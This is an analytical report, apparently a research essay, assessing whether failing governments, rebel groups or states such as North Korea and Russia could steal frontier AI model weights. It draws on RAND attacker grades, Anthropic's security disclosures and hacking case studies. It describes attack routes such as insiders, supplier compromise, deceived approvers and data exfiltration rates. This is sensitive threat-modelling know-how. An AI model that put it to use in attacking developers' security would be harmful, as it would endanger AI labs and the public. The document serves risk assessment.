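Anthropic's own plans are more modest than the industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to alone. For novel weapons, the company promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For automated research, it promises to complete ambitious security research projects and to monitor its internal development closely. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to improve its security while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence.

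The policy does make two conditional promises. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them. Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, where several developers are close together and some are poorly protected.

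That situation may already exist. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold. The company based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. Either way, Anthropic has now crossed one of the two thresholds at which it thinks the industry should have SL4, but its policy doesn't require it to have SL4.

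Anthropic almost certainly lacks protection against the most capable attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that month, relays Anthropic's statement that its protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. The claim about other companies is only Anthropic's opinion, but it fits the outside estimates. Anthropic's admission about its own protections is more believable because it is awkward for the company to make.

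Anthropic's plans suggest that the gap will last for some time. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap set a target of 1 July 2027 for achieving a strong majority of a list of security improvements. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to learn how much extreme security would slow down work, and it planned to run models for customers in isolated environments "in the near future". But the prototypes did not focus on equally strong physical security, and the company added the physical security of data centres as a goal only that month, as it prepared to build more of its own.

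All these goals and results come from the company itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting. It also warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the security works.

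SL5 is even further away. In May 2025 Thiergart said that her task force wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years, by about mid-2028. She thought a developer could reach SL4 without help from the rest of the industry, but that SL5 would require AI companies, cloud companies and the US government to cooperate. Many of the measures governments use to protect secrets would suit AI companies badly. Security clearances take too long, many of the best engineers are not US citizens, and strict separation between teams would slow research too much. It was also unclear whether a model could serve customers at all under SL5. She thought the effort had started about three years late.

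The delay in moving beyond SL3 makes little difference to an embattled actor working alone, because an attacker that can't get past SL3 is no worse off when a developer adds more security. It does matter if the actor has a patron with a capable intelligence service, because that service would be attacking companies that don't claim to be able to stop it.

### Would a thief pick the weakest place?

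A thief can choose a company with weaker defenses. A major power racing for the strongest AI might insist on one particular model, but a militia or a desperate government would probably settle for any model clearly better than what it can download for free. If some developers really are far below SL3, they are the natural targets.

The same model can also be in several places. According to Anthropic's February report, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. Versions for national security customers run on Amazon's separate clouds for secret and top-secret work, where every user needs a clearance. Each extra location adds staff, equipment and ways in, but not every one is weak, since the biggest cloud companies have been defending themselves against states for longer than most AI companies have existed.

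Newer facilities are more worrying. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the rapid addition of computing power from providers with uneven security among the trends that Anthropic expects to make its weights harder to protect. Another is that, as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to imitate a model from its answers, theft becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants a model without safeguards.

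A supplier can undo a developer's precautions. In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models. They had access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or got into the company's core networks.

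The defences around the weights may well have worked in that case, since the contractors' key let them use models but not copy them. But people with modest skills and a job at a supplier got further than the company wanted, and its monitoring apparently didn't detect them. A thief who got into a place that held a copy of the weights might also have gone undetected for two weeks.

An attacker can target the weakest location only if it knows which one that is, and developers try to hide this. When Anthropic listed its ten notable controls again in August 2026, it withheld caveats about six of them and didn't say which six. A state that has spied on the industry for years may know the weakest location anyway. An embattled actor with a few months and perhaps one serious attempt would mostly be guessing, unless an insider told it where to look. Without that help, its chance of success is closer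 to what it would be at a typical location than at the weakest one.

### What has leaked so far?

Both known leaks of leading models' weights began with people who had received a copy legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later a download link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In January 2024 a user posted a Mistral model on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

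Neither leak required hacking the developer, so neither shows that an outsider could have broken in. Both developers had given copies to people whose computers they didn't control, which the leading closed developers now mostly avoid. The cases support the idea that a thief would do better to try customers and partners first. A rebel movement with a sympathiser among the approved researchers could have got LLaMA for free even before it was posted on 4chan.

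A hacker broke into OpenAI in early 2023 but didn't get model weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system and taken details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

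If they were right, someone with far fewer resources than a state got into the internal discussions of a leading AI company. This fits RAND's scores, in which weak attackers do well at getting in but much less well at reaching the weights. But it is only one case, and we don't know from the public account whether the hacker tried to go further. OpenAI's security in early 2023 is also a poor guide to its security now.

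Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and nobody copied any in the April 2026 incident at Anthropic's suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic judged that, given its safeguards, theft of its weights was an unlikely way for someone to get sustained help with weapons.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the defences work. OpenAI's intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year, and a company that has lost its weights may not know it. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet. A rebel movement or a failing regime might find secrecy harder, because it would need chips, engineers and probably outside help to run the model, and the people involved could talk. So it is more likely that a state has secretly stolen frontier weights than that an embattled actor has done so alone. There is also no public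 sign that such an actor has seriously tried, so the developers' defences remain untested against one.

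## What can the intelligence services of a collapsing government do?

Intelligence services watch their own population, hack targets in other countries, and recruit and run agents abroad. A service that is good at one of these may be poor at the others. Stealing model weights requires hacking targets or running agents abroad. Domestic surveillance helps little, because the leading closed developers are in countries where a failing regime does not control the police or the telephone companies.

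Domestic surveillance is also much easier. A state can buy ready-made monitoring equipment, order a phone company to install it, and arrest anyone who won't hand over a password. None of this requires finding a software flaw or fooling a trained security team.

### Syria under Assad

Syria is the best-documented case, because journalists got into the government's archives after it fell in December 2024. The Syrian outlet SIRAJ and its partners worked through more than 134,000 leaked files, mostly from two intelligence agencies. SIRAJ's *Damascus Dossier* describes how the agencies used devices that imitate a phone mast to locate people. They tracked 233 civilians this way to arrest them. The method still worked shortly before the government fell. Apparently in November 2024, four intelligence branches asked for help finding 19 people, and caught four of them. But the operators had learned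 to use the devices from Chinese instructors, and a fake phone mast in Damascus would not help them steal model weights from a company in California.

The regime's best-known hackers abroad were the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Assad from 2011. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, its members tricked people into giving up passwords, then used them to deface websites, steal email and take over social media accounts. In April 2013 a member used a news organisation's Twitter account to announce falsely that a bomb had gone off at the White House. Later that year the group took control of a US Marine Corps recruiting site through an outside vendor. It also repeatedly attacked the US president's executive office but never got into an account. The department's *Two Members of Syrian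 Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy*, about a later indictment, also gives targeted phishing as the main method. These are prosecutors' allegations, but prosecutors have little reason to understate a group's abilities.

By 2021 the Syrian Electronic Army belonged to the state. *Taking Action Against Hackers in Pakistan and Syria* (Dvilyanski and Agranovich, 2021), a report from Meta's security staff, linked it to Air Force Intelligence, a second group to a separate unit of the same agency, and a third to people associated with the government. All three used fake apps and login pages to target Syrians, including activists, rescue workers and rebel fighters. They wrote some of their spyware and used commercial tools for the rest. One new program was good enough that only one antivirus engine detected it. The third group relied on commercial spyware that antivirus software already recognised,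 which probably made the group less effective. Joining the state doesn't seem to have made the Syrian Electronic Army more ambitious, since its targets shifted from American institutions in 2013 to the regime's domestic enemies in 2021.

Former officers describe a service that was hardly capable of more. In New Lines Magazine's *How Syria’s Dictatorship Lost the War of Information*, they recall that the directorate for monitoring communications began with 20 listeners and Chinese systems that China's army had already retired. Superiors rejected any security software that cost more than $50 a month. A modem that one officer requested in 2016 still hadn't arrived when the regime fell. Thirteen officers went to Russia for a month's course in information security, mainly for the $3,000 allowance. One of them estimated that the course cost the state half a million dollars or more, which is at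 least half of what RAND allows for a whole OC3 operation. The officers now live in exile and may exaggerate, but the simple methods described in the American and Meta accounts are consistent with their story.

Most of these operations fit OC2, the work of one capable professional over several weeks. A few involved several people for months and may have reached the lower end of OC3. None fits OC4, even though Syria had more than 14 major intelligence branches and could tap its own telephone network.

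### Libya and Sudan

Gaddafi's Libya spent heavily on surveillance equipment. *Revolutionary Risks*, a US military study of the 2011 war, puts the price of one interception system, EAGLE from the French company Amesys, at about €10 million. According to a person involved in the installation, the system became fully operational in early 2010, after about a year and a half, and captured 98 percent of the country's internet traffic. Equipment from a South African company recorded 30 to 40 million minutes of phone calls a month.

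EAGLE alone cost more than the $10 million RAND allows for an entire OC4 operation, but it worked only on traffic that crossed Libya's own network and couldn't break into a foreign company. It could still expose exiles who wrote to people at home, and a leaked manual for the system included the email contacts of a 72-year-old opposition leader abroad. Suppliers also have more reason to hesitate over such sales today. FIDH, a human rights federation, reports that Amesys and four of its executives were indicted in France in 2021 for complicity in torture.

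The regime's hackers were less impressive than its equipment. Aikins's *Jamming Tripoli* describes one who got into a dissident's Facebook account and recorded her Skype calls, which regime supporters then made public. RFE/RL describes a loose "Electronic Army" that also tried to get YouTube videos removed by reporting them for copyright infringement. After the uprising began, the government brought in hackers from China and Eastern Europe, according to telecom employees in Global Voices' *Libya* (2011). Their work included blocking websites, phishing for Facebook passwords and writing viruses. Libya's own hackers therefore rate OC2, and the hired hackers might have raised that to OC3.

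Libya did have operatives abroad, who in 1984 fired on a demonstration outside the Libyan embassy in London and killed a British police officer. But a service that is good at shooting at exiles may never have tried to persuade an engineer to copy closely guarded model weights, which takes different skills.

Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service (NISS), which served Omar al-Bashir until his fall in 2019, bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. The spyware could remotely infect a chosen phone or computer, copy its files and record conversations. It had a longer reach than EAGLE because it didn't depend on control of the national network. In 2015 hackers published Hacking Team's internal records, and The Intercept (2015) found Sudan among the company's customers.

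The leaked papers show that such a purchase can be quick. According to The Daily Dot, Hacking Team made NISS an offer on 1 June 2012, and they signed a contract that same month. ITPro's *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'* puts the contract value at 960,000. The Daily Dot gives the price as €480,000, but Dabanga's *'Hacking Team company sold surveillance tools to Sudan'* describes an invoice for that amount as a 50 percent payment. At the exchange rate Dabanga uses, the full price was a little over $1 million, the entire budget of an OC3 operation.

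NISS also depended on Hacking Team's willingness to keep supplying it. Hacking Team told UN investigators that it had no business relationship with Sudan, and Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* says the company appears to have cancelled the contract after the UN received a request to investigate. NISS bought a capable product, but there is no public sign that it had a team able to get through a well-defended network on its own, so OC2 is the fairest grade.

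### Myanmar and Venezuela

Myanmar's generals, who seized power in 2021, have a similar record. Files that leaked in 2025 from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, described filtering and monitoring equipment at internet providers across Myanmar. There is no well-known case of the junta's hackers breaking into a well-protected company abroad.

In 2021 US prosecutors charged two Myanmar citizens in New York with plotting to injure or kill their country's ambassador to the United Nations, who had opposed the coup. The prosecutors said the plan came from an arms dealer in Thailand who sold weapons to Myanmar's military. The FBI stopped the plot before anyone was hurt. Whether or not the junta ordered it, this was an amateurish attempt at violence, and recruiting someone inside a company takes much more patience. The junta also rates as OC2.

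Nicolás Maduro's government could spy on Venezuelans on a huge scale. Telefónica, a Spanish company with a large mobile network in Venezuela, reported that in 2021 the authorities had it intercept more than a fifth of its lines there. In 2019, internet users in the country who typed the correct address of an opposition volunteer site landed on a fake copy that collected their details. Whoever controls a country's internet providers can easily redirect users this way, but the method doesn't work on AI company employees in San Francisco.

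Venezuela had more reach through people than through hacking. Chilean prosecutors concluded that a criminal gang kidnapped and killed a dissident Venezuelan officer in Chile in 2024 on orders from Caracas. A government with such contacts might well threaten an employee's relatives, and RAND expects extortion to be one of the methods that work for OC3 attackers against an average company. So OC2 is about right for Venezuela's hacking and OC3 for its operations through people.

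### How firm are these grades?

RAND has not graded any of these services, so the grades are inferences from what is publicly known.

| Regime | Likely best operation against an AI developer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assad's Syria | OC2, perhaps weak OC3 | Phishing and simple spyware; repeated failure against a well-defended target |
| Gaddafi's Libya | OC2, perhaps OC3 with hired hackers | Expensive systems that worked only at home |
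| Bashir's Sudan | OC2 | Dependence on one foreign product and its seller |
| Myanmar's junta | OC2 | No well-known break-in at a protected foreign company |
| Maduro's Venezuela | OC2 for hacking, OC3 through people | Mass interception at home; violent contacts abroad |

The grades could be too low, because good operations stay secret. Many security experts told RAND that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is least likely to affect the grades for Syria and Libya, because reporters walked through the intelligence offices in both capitals after the governments fell. They found monitoring equipment and files on dissidents but, as far as anyone has reported, no sign of a secret team of elite hackers. The other three governments' archives are still closed, so their grades are more likely to be too low.

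Recruiting an insider would also lift any of the five to OC3 at a stroke.

### What collapse does to a service

These grades describe the services in fairly normal times. During a collapse, most of what they depend on gets worse.

A collapsing government first loses the ability to pay its people properly. Syrian officers and soldiers were earning about $20 a month by 2023, according to New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army*. A conscript told Reuters, in *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria*, that he got the equivalent of $40. People with technical skills have better options. Two members of the Syrian Electronic Army allegedly began extorting American and other businesses for their own profit in about 2013, while the regime was still fighting to survive. In Sudan, former NISS men mutinied in Khartoum in January 2020 because they thought their severance pay was too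 low.

Skilled people also leave. SIRAJ interviewed Waseem Hassan, a telecommunications engineer whom an intelligence branch had told to build a program that would detect groups of activists from their phone calls. The head of the branch wanted it built in-house because buying one abroad would take too long. Hassan defected instead. Losing one engineer can hurt a service more than losing a tenth of its riflemen, because it may be unable to keep using a system that only that engineer understood.

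Embassies give spies diplomatic cover and a safe place to work. Libya's ambassador in Washington broke with Gaddafi in February 2011, within days of the first protests, and many Western governments expelled Syrian diplomats in 2012. A regime that loses an embassy this way can still use travellers and relatives abroad, but recruiting someone at an AI company becomes slower and riskier.

A collapsing government's own forces can also be hacked. In early summer 2024, Syrian officers began installing an app that seemed to come from a charity run by Assad's wife. It promised about $40 a month and asked for each user's rank and exact unit. It also installed SpyMax, spyware that sells for about $500 and circulates free in pirated versions. Meta had caught pro-government hackers using the same product against Syrians three years earlier. The app may have had thousands of victims, but that estimate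 rests partly on payment figures posted by the attackers, who have not been identified.

Similarly, Dvilyanski and Agranovich found that a hacking group from Pakistan stepped up its spying on people connected to the Afghan government between April and August 2021, as that government collapsed and lost Kabul.

A service with this many leaks would struggle to hide a plan to steal an AI company's model weights. If another state learned of the plan, it could warn the developer, which might then look for the intruder or suspend a suspected employee.

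Allies also notice the leaks. Iran installed a joint intelligence system inside Syria's Military Security but removed it after six months because it thought its data was leaking, according to former officers who spoke to New Lines Magazine. Russia cooperated only symbolically. Foreign help was also vulnerable to attack. An Israeli strike in December 2023 killed Razi Mousavi, the main channel for Iranian interests in Syria (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and Reuters reports that many Iranian advisers left after further strikes the next spring.

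Emergency measures can even weaken an intelligence service's own surveillance. When Gaddafi's government cut off the internet in 2011, the opposition moved to satellite links, and the government's expensive monitoring systems had no traffic left to monitor on the disconnected network.

Finally, even intelligence staff have to help hold the front. In the last week of the war, Syria's Air Force Intelligence, which housed two of the country's hacking groups, accused its men of "laxity" at roadside checkpoints and threatened to punish them if they didn't fight. An agency struggling to staff its checkpoints is unlikely to start a long operation against an AI lab in California.

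### A year's work in eleven days

Syrian rebels began their offensive on 27 November 2024. Aleppo fell on 29 November and Hama on 5 December. Iran's consulate in Damascus was empty that evening, according to former employees quoted by The Times of Israel. Assad was gone by 8 December, according to ABC News' *How it happened*. The EU's asylum agency, EUAA, reports that the rebels outpaced Russia's military response.

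RAND models an OC4 operation as 100 people working for a year. In the eleven days it took Assad's government to fall, 100 people could have done about three person-years of work, or 3 percent of the total. To finish in time, Syria would have needed about 3,300 specialists, and even they couldn't have sped up the steps that require waiting, such as winning an employee's trust. An OC3 operation takes several months and an OC2 operation several weeks. Based on time alone, only an OC1 operation, the amateur grade, could have been completed in those eleven days.

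A regime that already had access to the weights when the front broke could still have had time to copy them, because a terabyte of data can leave an unrestricted network in little more than a day. But the preparation takes too long to start at that point, so a regime has to begin it well before its leaders are desperate.

Shortly before Assad's regime fell, its intelligence services were preparing for other threats. In September 2024 they were choosing staff for a counter-espionage course. In October, according to *Assad's war on journalists*, they approved an operation against SIRAJ's own reporters. Ahmad al-Sharaa, who led the offensive that toppled Assad, later said that his side had planned it for five years and that the regime knew about the plan. If so, the regime had time to prepare but didn't believe it was about to fall.

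Other collapses take longer. About six months passed between the start of the Libyan uprising and the rebels' capture of Tripoli, long enough for an OC3 operation but not an OC4 one. Gaddafi's government spent those months blocking websites and breaking into its opponents' accounts. No foreign company then had a file that might have changed the course of the war, so a regime today might choose differently, but it would still have to divert its few good hackers from the fighting.

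A regime can also lose its leader overnight. US forces captured Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, in a raid that took a few hours. Cuba said 32 of its personnel died in the raid, which suggests he relied heavily on foreigners for his safety.

A collapsing government therefore tends to lack the means to steal model weights by the time it has the motive. During a slow decline, its leaders have time but usually believe they will survive. Once they see the end coming, they may be willing to risk everything, but by then it is too late to start a new operation.

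### North Korea and Iran

Poverty alone doesn't explain the low grades, because North Korea is poor and its hackers are among the most successful in the world. RAND cites a defector's 2015 estimate that the country spent 10 to 20 percent of its military budget (about $400 million to $800 million) on cyber operations. Even the lower figure would pay for 40 operations at the OC4 limit of $10 million. South Korea's defence ministry put North Korea's cyber workforce at about 6,800 people in 2022, enough for 68 teams of 100, though many of those people must do support work. Both figures are rough, but North Korea would still have enough money and people for an OC4 operation if they were ten times too high.

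The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest such theft then known. The thieves compromised a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software and altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so that several people approved a transfer they didn't understand. An AI developer's rule that two people must approve any access to model weights would also fail if attackers deceived both of them.

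But stealing cryptocurrency is easier in one important way, because a fraudulent transfer is a tiny message that moves the money within minutes, while a thief of model weights still has to get a huge file past any limits on outgoing data.

North Korea also places workers in Western companies. Thousands of its technicians have applied for remote jobs under false identities, often with help from people in the United States who keep the company laptops in their homes so that the workers appear to be there. One woman in Arizona helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American companies and was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. In another case, US prosecutors said someone overseas had used the scheme to access the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

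RAND considers it almost hopeless for an OC3 actor to get its own candidates hired. North Korea does this routinely, while the five failing regimes have not shown that they can. Most of the North Korean workers want wages, and a remote programmer is very unlikely to be among the few people who can copy a frontier model. Still, such a worker could give North Korean hackers their first foothold. North Korea can probably mount OC4 operations, and an AI developer at SL3 shouldn't expect to stop all of them.

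Iran is richer but has been under sanctions for decades. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of data from about 320 universities worldwide, largely on behalf of the Revolutionary Guards. That is far larger than a frontier model's weights, but it averages about 100 gigabytes per university, and universities are much easier to steal from than AI companies. Iran has also recruited at least one valuable insider. Monica Witt, a former counterintelligence specialist in the US Air Force, defected in 2013 and, according to prosecutors, helped Iran target her former colleagues. Judging by this record, the best Iranian operations also belong in OC4.

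In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran for twelve days and killed the intelligence chief of the Revolutionary Guards. During the same weeks, Iranian hackers tried to steal the logins of Israeli security experts and computer scientists. So a capable service can keep hacking through a crisis about as long as the one that ended Assad's rule. But Iran's government still controlled the capital, its staff still had a state to work for, and phishing is among the easiest operations to continue.

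### Would such a service survive its own regime's crisis?

Unlike Assad's Syria, North Korea has invested steadily in hacking for decades, under a government that firmly controls its people. It picks out gifted children early, trains them for years and gives successful hackers privileges that few other North Koreans have. Syria's security services, by contrast, recruited largely from students with the lowest school grades, according to one of the former officers.

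If North Korea began to fail, its hackers might be the last part of the state to stop working. They earn foreign currency, so a regime short of money would have a strong reason to protect them. Many work from China or other countries, away from any fighting. But the regime keeps them loyal by holding their families hostage at home, and that threat would weaken as the state did. Hackers abroad who control stolen cryptocurrency could then keep it. China might also expel them or put them to work for itself.

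The danger would probably be greatest at the start of the crisis, when the teams were still intact and some already had access to foreign companies' networks. A regime that had quietly broken into an AI developer a year earlier, perhaps to steal money or ideas, might need days rather than months to go after the weights.

Russia would retain much more capacity. Its intelligence services are among the few that RAND credits with OC5 operations and more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a crisis wiped out 95 percent of that capacity, Russia could still mount about five OC4 operations a year. Its stock of undisclosed software flaws would lose value slowly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) found that such flaws and the tools built on them last almost seven years on average.

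Some agents have also gone on to spy for a collapsed state's successor. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and kept spying for Russia until his arrest in 1994. Robert Hanssen of the FBI broke off contact in December 1991, as the Soviet Union dissolved, but resumed spying for Moscow in 1999. Vasili Mitrokhin, a former archivist for the KGB, the Soviet security service, instead defected to Britain in 1992 with a huge collection of notes on its secrets.

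The Soviet collapse was fairly orderly, though, and Russia took over the foreign intelligence service almost at once. A violent break-up with several rival governments could damage a service far more, because officers would have to decide whose orders to follow. Still, a failing Russia could probably keep some OC4 teams going for a year or more. Its leaders could attempt the theft with their own service, without the patron that other embattled actors would need.

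## What have rebel movements and coup factions shown they can do?

Armed and opposition movements have broken into soldiers' phones, telephone companies, a national railway and an airline. In the known cases they mostly relied on old software flaws, weak passwords and reworked versions of other people's tools. The simpler operations fit RAND's OC2 category, and the more advanced ones fit OC3, which includes well-resourced terrorist organisations. None of the victims seems to have been as well protected as a leading AI developer is today.

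### Spyware on soldiers' phones

Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that took control of Gaza in 2007, began hacking with crude mass emails. In a campaign that began in 2013, its hackers sent Israelis malware disguised as pornographic videos and counted on victims being too embarrassed to tell their IT departments. *The cyber strategy and operations of Hamas* (Handler, 2022) describes how the lures became more personal. By 2017 Hamas was approaching soldiers through fake Facebook accounts, and in 2018 it offered them a World Cup scores app called Golden Cup.

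The Golden Cup app provided the features it advertised. It passed the security checks on Google's app store because it downloaded its spyware only after installation. Within a few weeks, before army security noticed, Hamas had collected unpublished information about Israeli bases, offices and armoured vehicles. Hamas also used a running app to get the phone numbers of soldiers who jogged near a sensitive site, then sent them a second app that installed spyware.

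This was clever, but a soldier's phone is a much easier target than a company network watched by a security team. Frontier model weights aren't stored on phones, though an infected phone could still give a thief a password or material to blackmail an employee.

Handler compares Hamas to a "green hat" hacker, a newcomer who lacks sophistication but is keen to learn. The group improved, and in April 2022 the Israeli security firm Cybereason described a Hamas campaign using previously undocumented malware that was better at hiding. Hamas did this from a territory that had ten to twelve hours of electricity a day and where Israel controlled the telecommunications. Iran and Qatar provided money, safe havens and weapons technology, though Handler leaves open how far Iran's help extended to hacking. Hamas also allegedly ran a hacking facility in Turkey. A unit that runs campaigns for years with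 its own malware probably belongs at the lower end of OC3.

Hamas's hacking survived an Israeli air strike on its cyber headquarters in 2019, but apparently not the war that began on 7 October 2023. Dark Reading's *Hamas Cyberattacks Ceased After the Oct. 7 Terror Attack. But Why?* (2024) reported that hackers linked to Hamas seemed to have stopped, which puzzled experts. Iran's hackers carried on, and Google's *Tool of First Resort* describes their efforts as more focused after the 7 October attack. Bombing and power cuts are the obvious explanation for why Hamas's hackers stopped, though neither should have affected the alleged facility in Turkey. A movement fighting for survival, like a collapsing government, may lose its hackers when it needs them most.

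The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, or people aligned with them have used simpler spyware. Lookout (2024), a mobile security company, traced a program it calls GuardZoo to a "Houthi-aligned" group that had been targeting Middle Eastern soldiers since October 2019. The group built GuardZoo on Dendroid, a commodity spyware program that leaked online in 2014, but wrote a new control system and added most of the more than 60 commands. Victims installed it from WhatsApp messages or websites, thinking it was, for example, a military handbook or a prayer app. Each newly infected phone then received a command to upload its map and route files, which can help locate enemy positions.

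Lookout counted more than 450 internet addresses belonging to victims, mostly in Yemen, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. It could do so partly because the hackers had left their server's logs unprotected. The logs also contained the server's serial number, which led to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates. Hackers this careless would have trouble staying hidden in an AI developer's network.

Dark Reading's *Houthi-Aligned APT Targets Mideast Militaries With 'GuardZoo' Spyware* (2024) describes the malware and methods as simple, so OC2 is a fair grade for the operation. Lookout mentions no help from a foreign state. But GuardZoo may not be the best the Houthi side has, since The Record's *Spyware attributed to pro-Houthi hackers used against militaries across Middle East* mentions a second pro-Houthi group, OilAlpha.

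### Break-ins at companies

A group known as Lebanese Cedar came closer to what a thief of model weights would have to do, because it got into companies' servers and stayed there. It had been active since 2012, and security firms first spotted it in 2015, according to *Lebanese Cedar APT group broke into telco and ISPs worldwide* (Paganini, 2021). The group began a new wave of attacks in early 2020. ClearSky, an Israeli security firm, counted 254 infected servers worldwide, according to the Jerusalem Post. The targets included Vodafone Egypt, Etisalat in the United Arab Emirates and an American hosting company. ClearSky believed the group had stolen information from many other companies over months and years.

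The hackers typically got in through internet-facing servers with known flaws, SecurityWeek reports, and many of their tools were open source. One of the flaws, in Oracle software, dated from 2012, so some victims had apparently left it unpatched for about eight years. By comparison, the average company in RAND's scoring exercise installs even difficult updates within a month. Getting in was therefore easy, but staying unnoticed inside telephone companies takes discipline, so the campaign as a whole deserves an OC3.

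The attribution to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, is less certain. ClearSky, quoted by Gizmodo, attributed the group to "the Lebanese government or a political group in Lebanon" and added that several indications linked it to Hezbollah's cyber unit. If the government ran Lebanese Cedar, the case is evidence of what intelligence services can do, not armed movements.

The Islamic State got its best-known stolen data from a volunteer. Ardit Ferizi, a young Kosovan living in Malaysia, gained administrator access to the server behind an American company's website in June 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIL-Linked Kosovo Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he searched the records of tens of thousands of customers for soldiers and government employees and found about 1,300. He gave their details to Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State recruiter, the same day. Hussain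 published them in August with a threat to kill the people listed.

Ferizi was an experienced criminal whom police in Kosovo had arrested several times, according to Lawfare, but this was still one man breaking into one poorly protected server, which is OC2 at most. The Islamic State seems to have contributed no hacking. Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, also hacked a government database for private information about Nigerian spies, according to Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors*.

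A sympathiser like Ferizi works for free and can have skills that none of the movement's members have. But the list of names Ferizi stole was small, and anyone with a social media account could use it. A frontier model is large, takes more than a social media account to use, and is on a much better protected network.

### The Belarusian Cyber Partisans

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans are probably the most capable publicly known hackers in any opposition movement. They formed in 2020, after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in an election widely regarded as fraudulent, and they want to overthrow him. They also work with a regiment of Belarusian volunteers that fights for Ukraine.

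A member interviewed for *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022), a Bloomberg Businessweek article, said the group had about 60 people, only about ten of whom did the hacking. Ten is also the size of RAND's model OC3 team. Another member said in DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* that the hackers were technology workers who had learned hacking as they went, so they didn't start out as RAND's "experienced professionals". Donations have since let some of them leave their jobs and hack full-time, according to The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*.

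In late January 2022, while Russia was moving troops and weapons into Belarus before its invasion of Ukraine, the group encrypted files on the state railway's computers. It offered to unlock them if the Russian troops left and the government freed certain political prisoners. Ticket systems failed, and railway employees reported that trains had stopped in several cities. According to Global Voices (2022), the group said it had spared the automation and security systems to avoid accidents. A month later Sergei Voitehowich, a former railway employee, said in Fortune (2022) that the hackers had damaged a traffic control system. The railway had already restored it, but people still couldn't buy tickets.

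Neither demand was met. Voitehowich thought the hacking, together with physical sabotage by other dissidents, had disrupted Russian military transport for a week in March. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and CEPA, a think tank, judged that the group had not yet extensively disrupted Russian operations.

The attack on Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, did more visible damage. On 28 July 2025 the Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, a pro-Ukrainian group whose members are unknown, shut down the airline's systems. Aeroflot cancelled 108 flights that day, about 42 percent of its schedule, according to Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot's aftermath* (2025). Outside analysts estimated the total damage at up to $50 million. A source at the airline played down the damage, saying internal systems were back within 24 hours.

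The Cyber Partisans say they got into Aeroflot's network by using the password of the company's director, who hadn't changed it since 2022, and by exploiting very old versions of Windows. An investigation by the Russian outlet The Bell, summarised in The Record's *Russia’s flagship airline hacked through little-known tech vendor, according to new report*, instead points to Bakka Soft, a small software contractor with remote access to the network. Some of the airline's servers also lacked two-step login. Both accounts could be true, because an attacker who enters through a contractor still needs passwords.

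Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia’s flagship airline* (2025) reports that the airline had a warning in January 2025, when somebody noticed the intruders in Bakka Soft's network. The company removed them but added no new protections, and they were back in May. By July they controlled the airline's central login system and could start wiping about 10,000 workstations.

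The claim most relevant to model theft is that the hackers took 22 terabytes of data, more than enough for the weights of a frontier model. If they copied it between early May and the attack, they averaged about 3 megabytes a second, and one terabyte would have taken four days. If they copied it over the full year that Silent Crow claimed to have had access, a terabyte would have taken about 17 days. At 100 kilobytes a second, all 22 terabytes would have taken about seven years.

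The full amount is unproven. The hackers published a little over three gigabytes, and a person close to Russia's transport ministry said on the day of the attack that there was still no proof of a leak. If the claim is true, either Aeroflot had no effective limit on outgoing data or nobody was monitoring it.

### How much did defectors and weak targets help?

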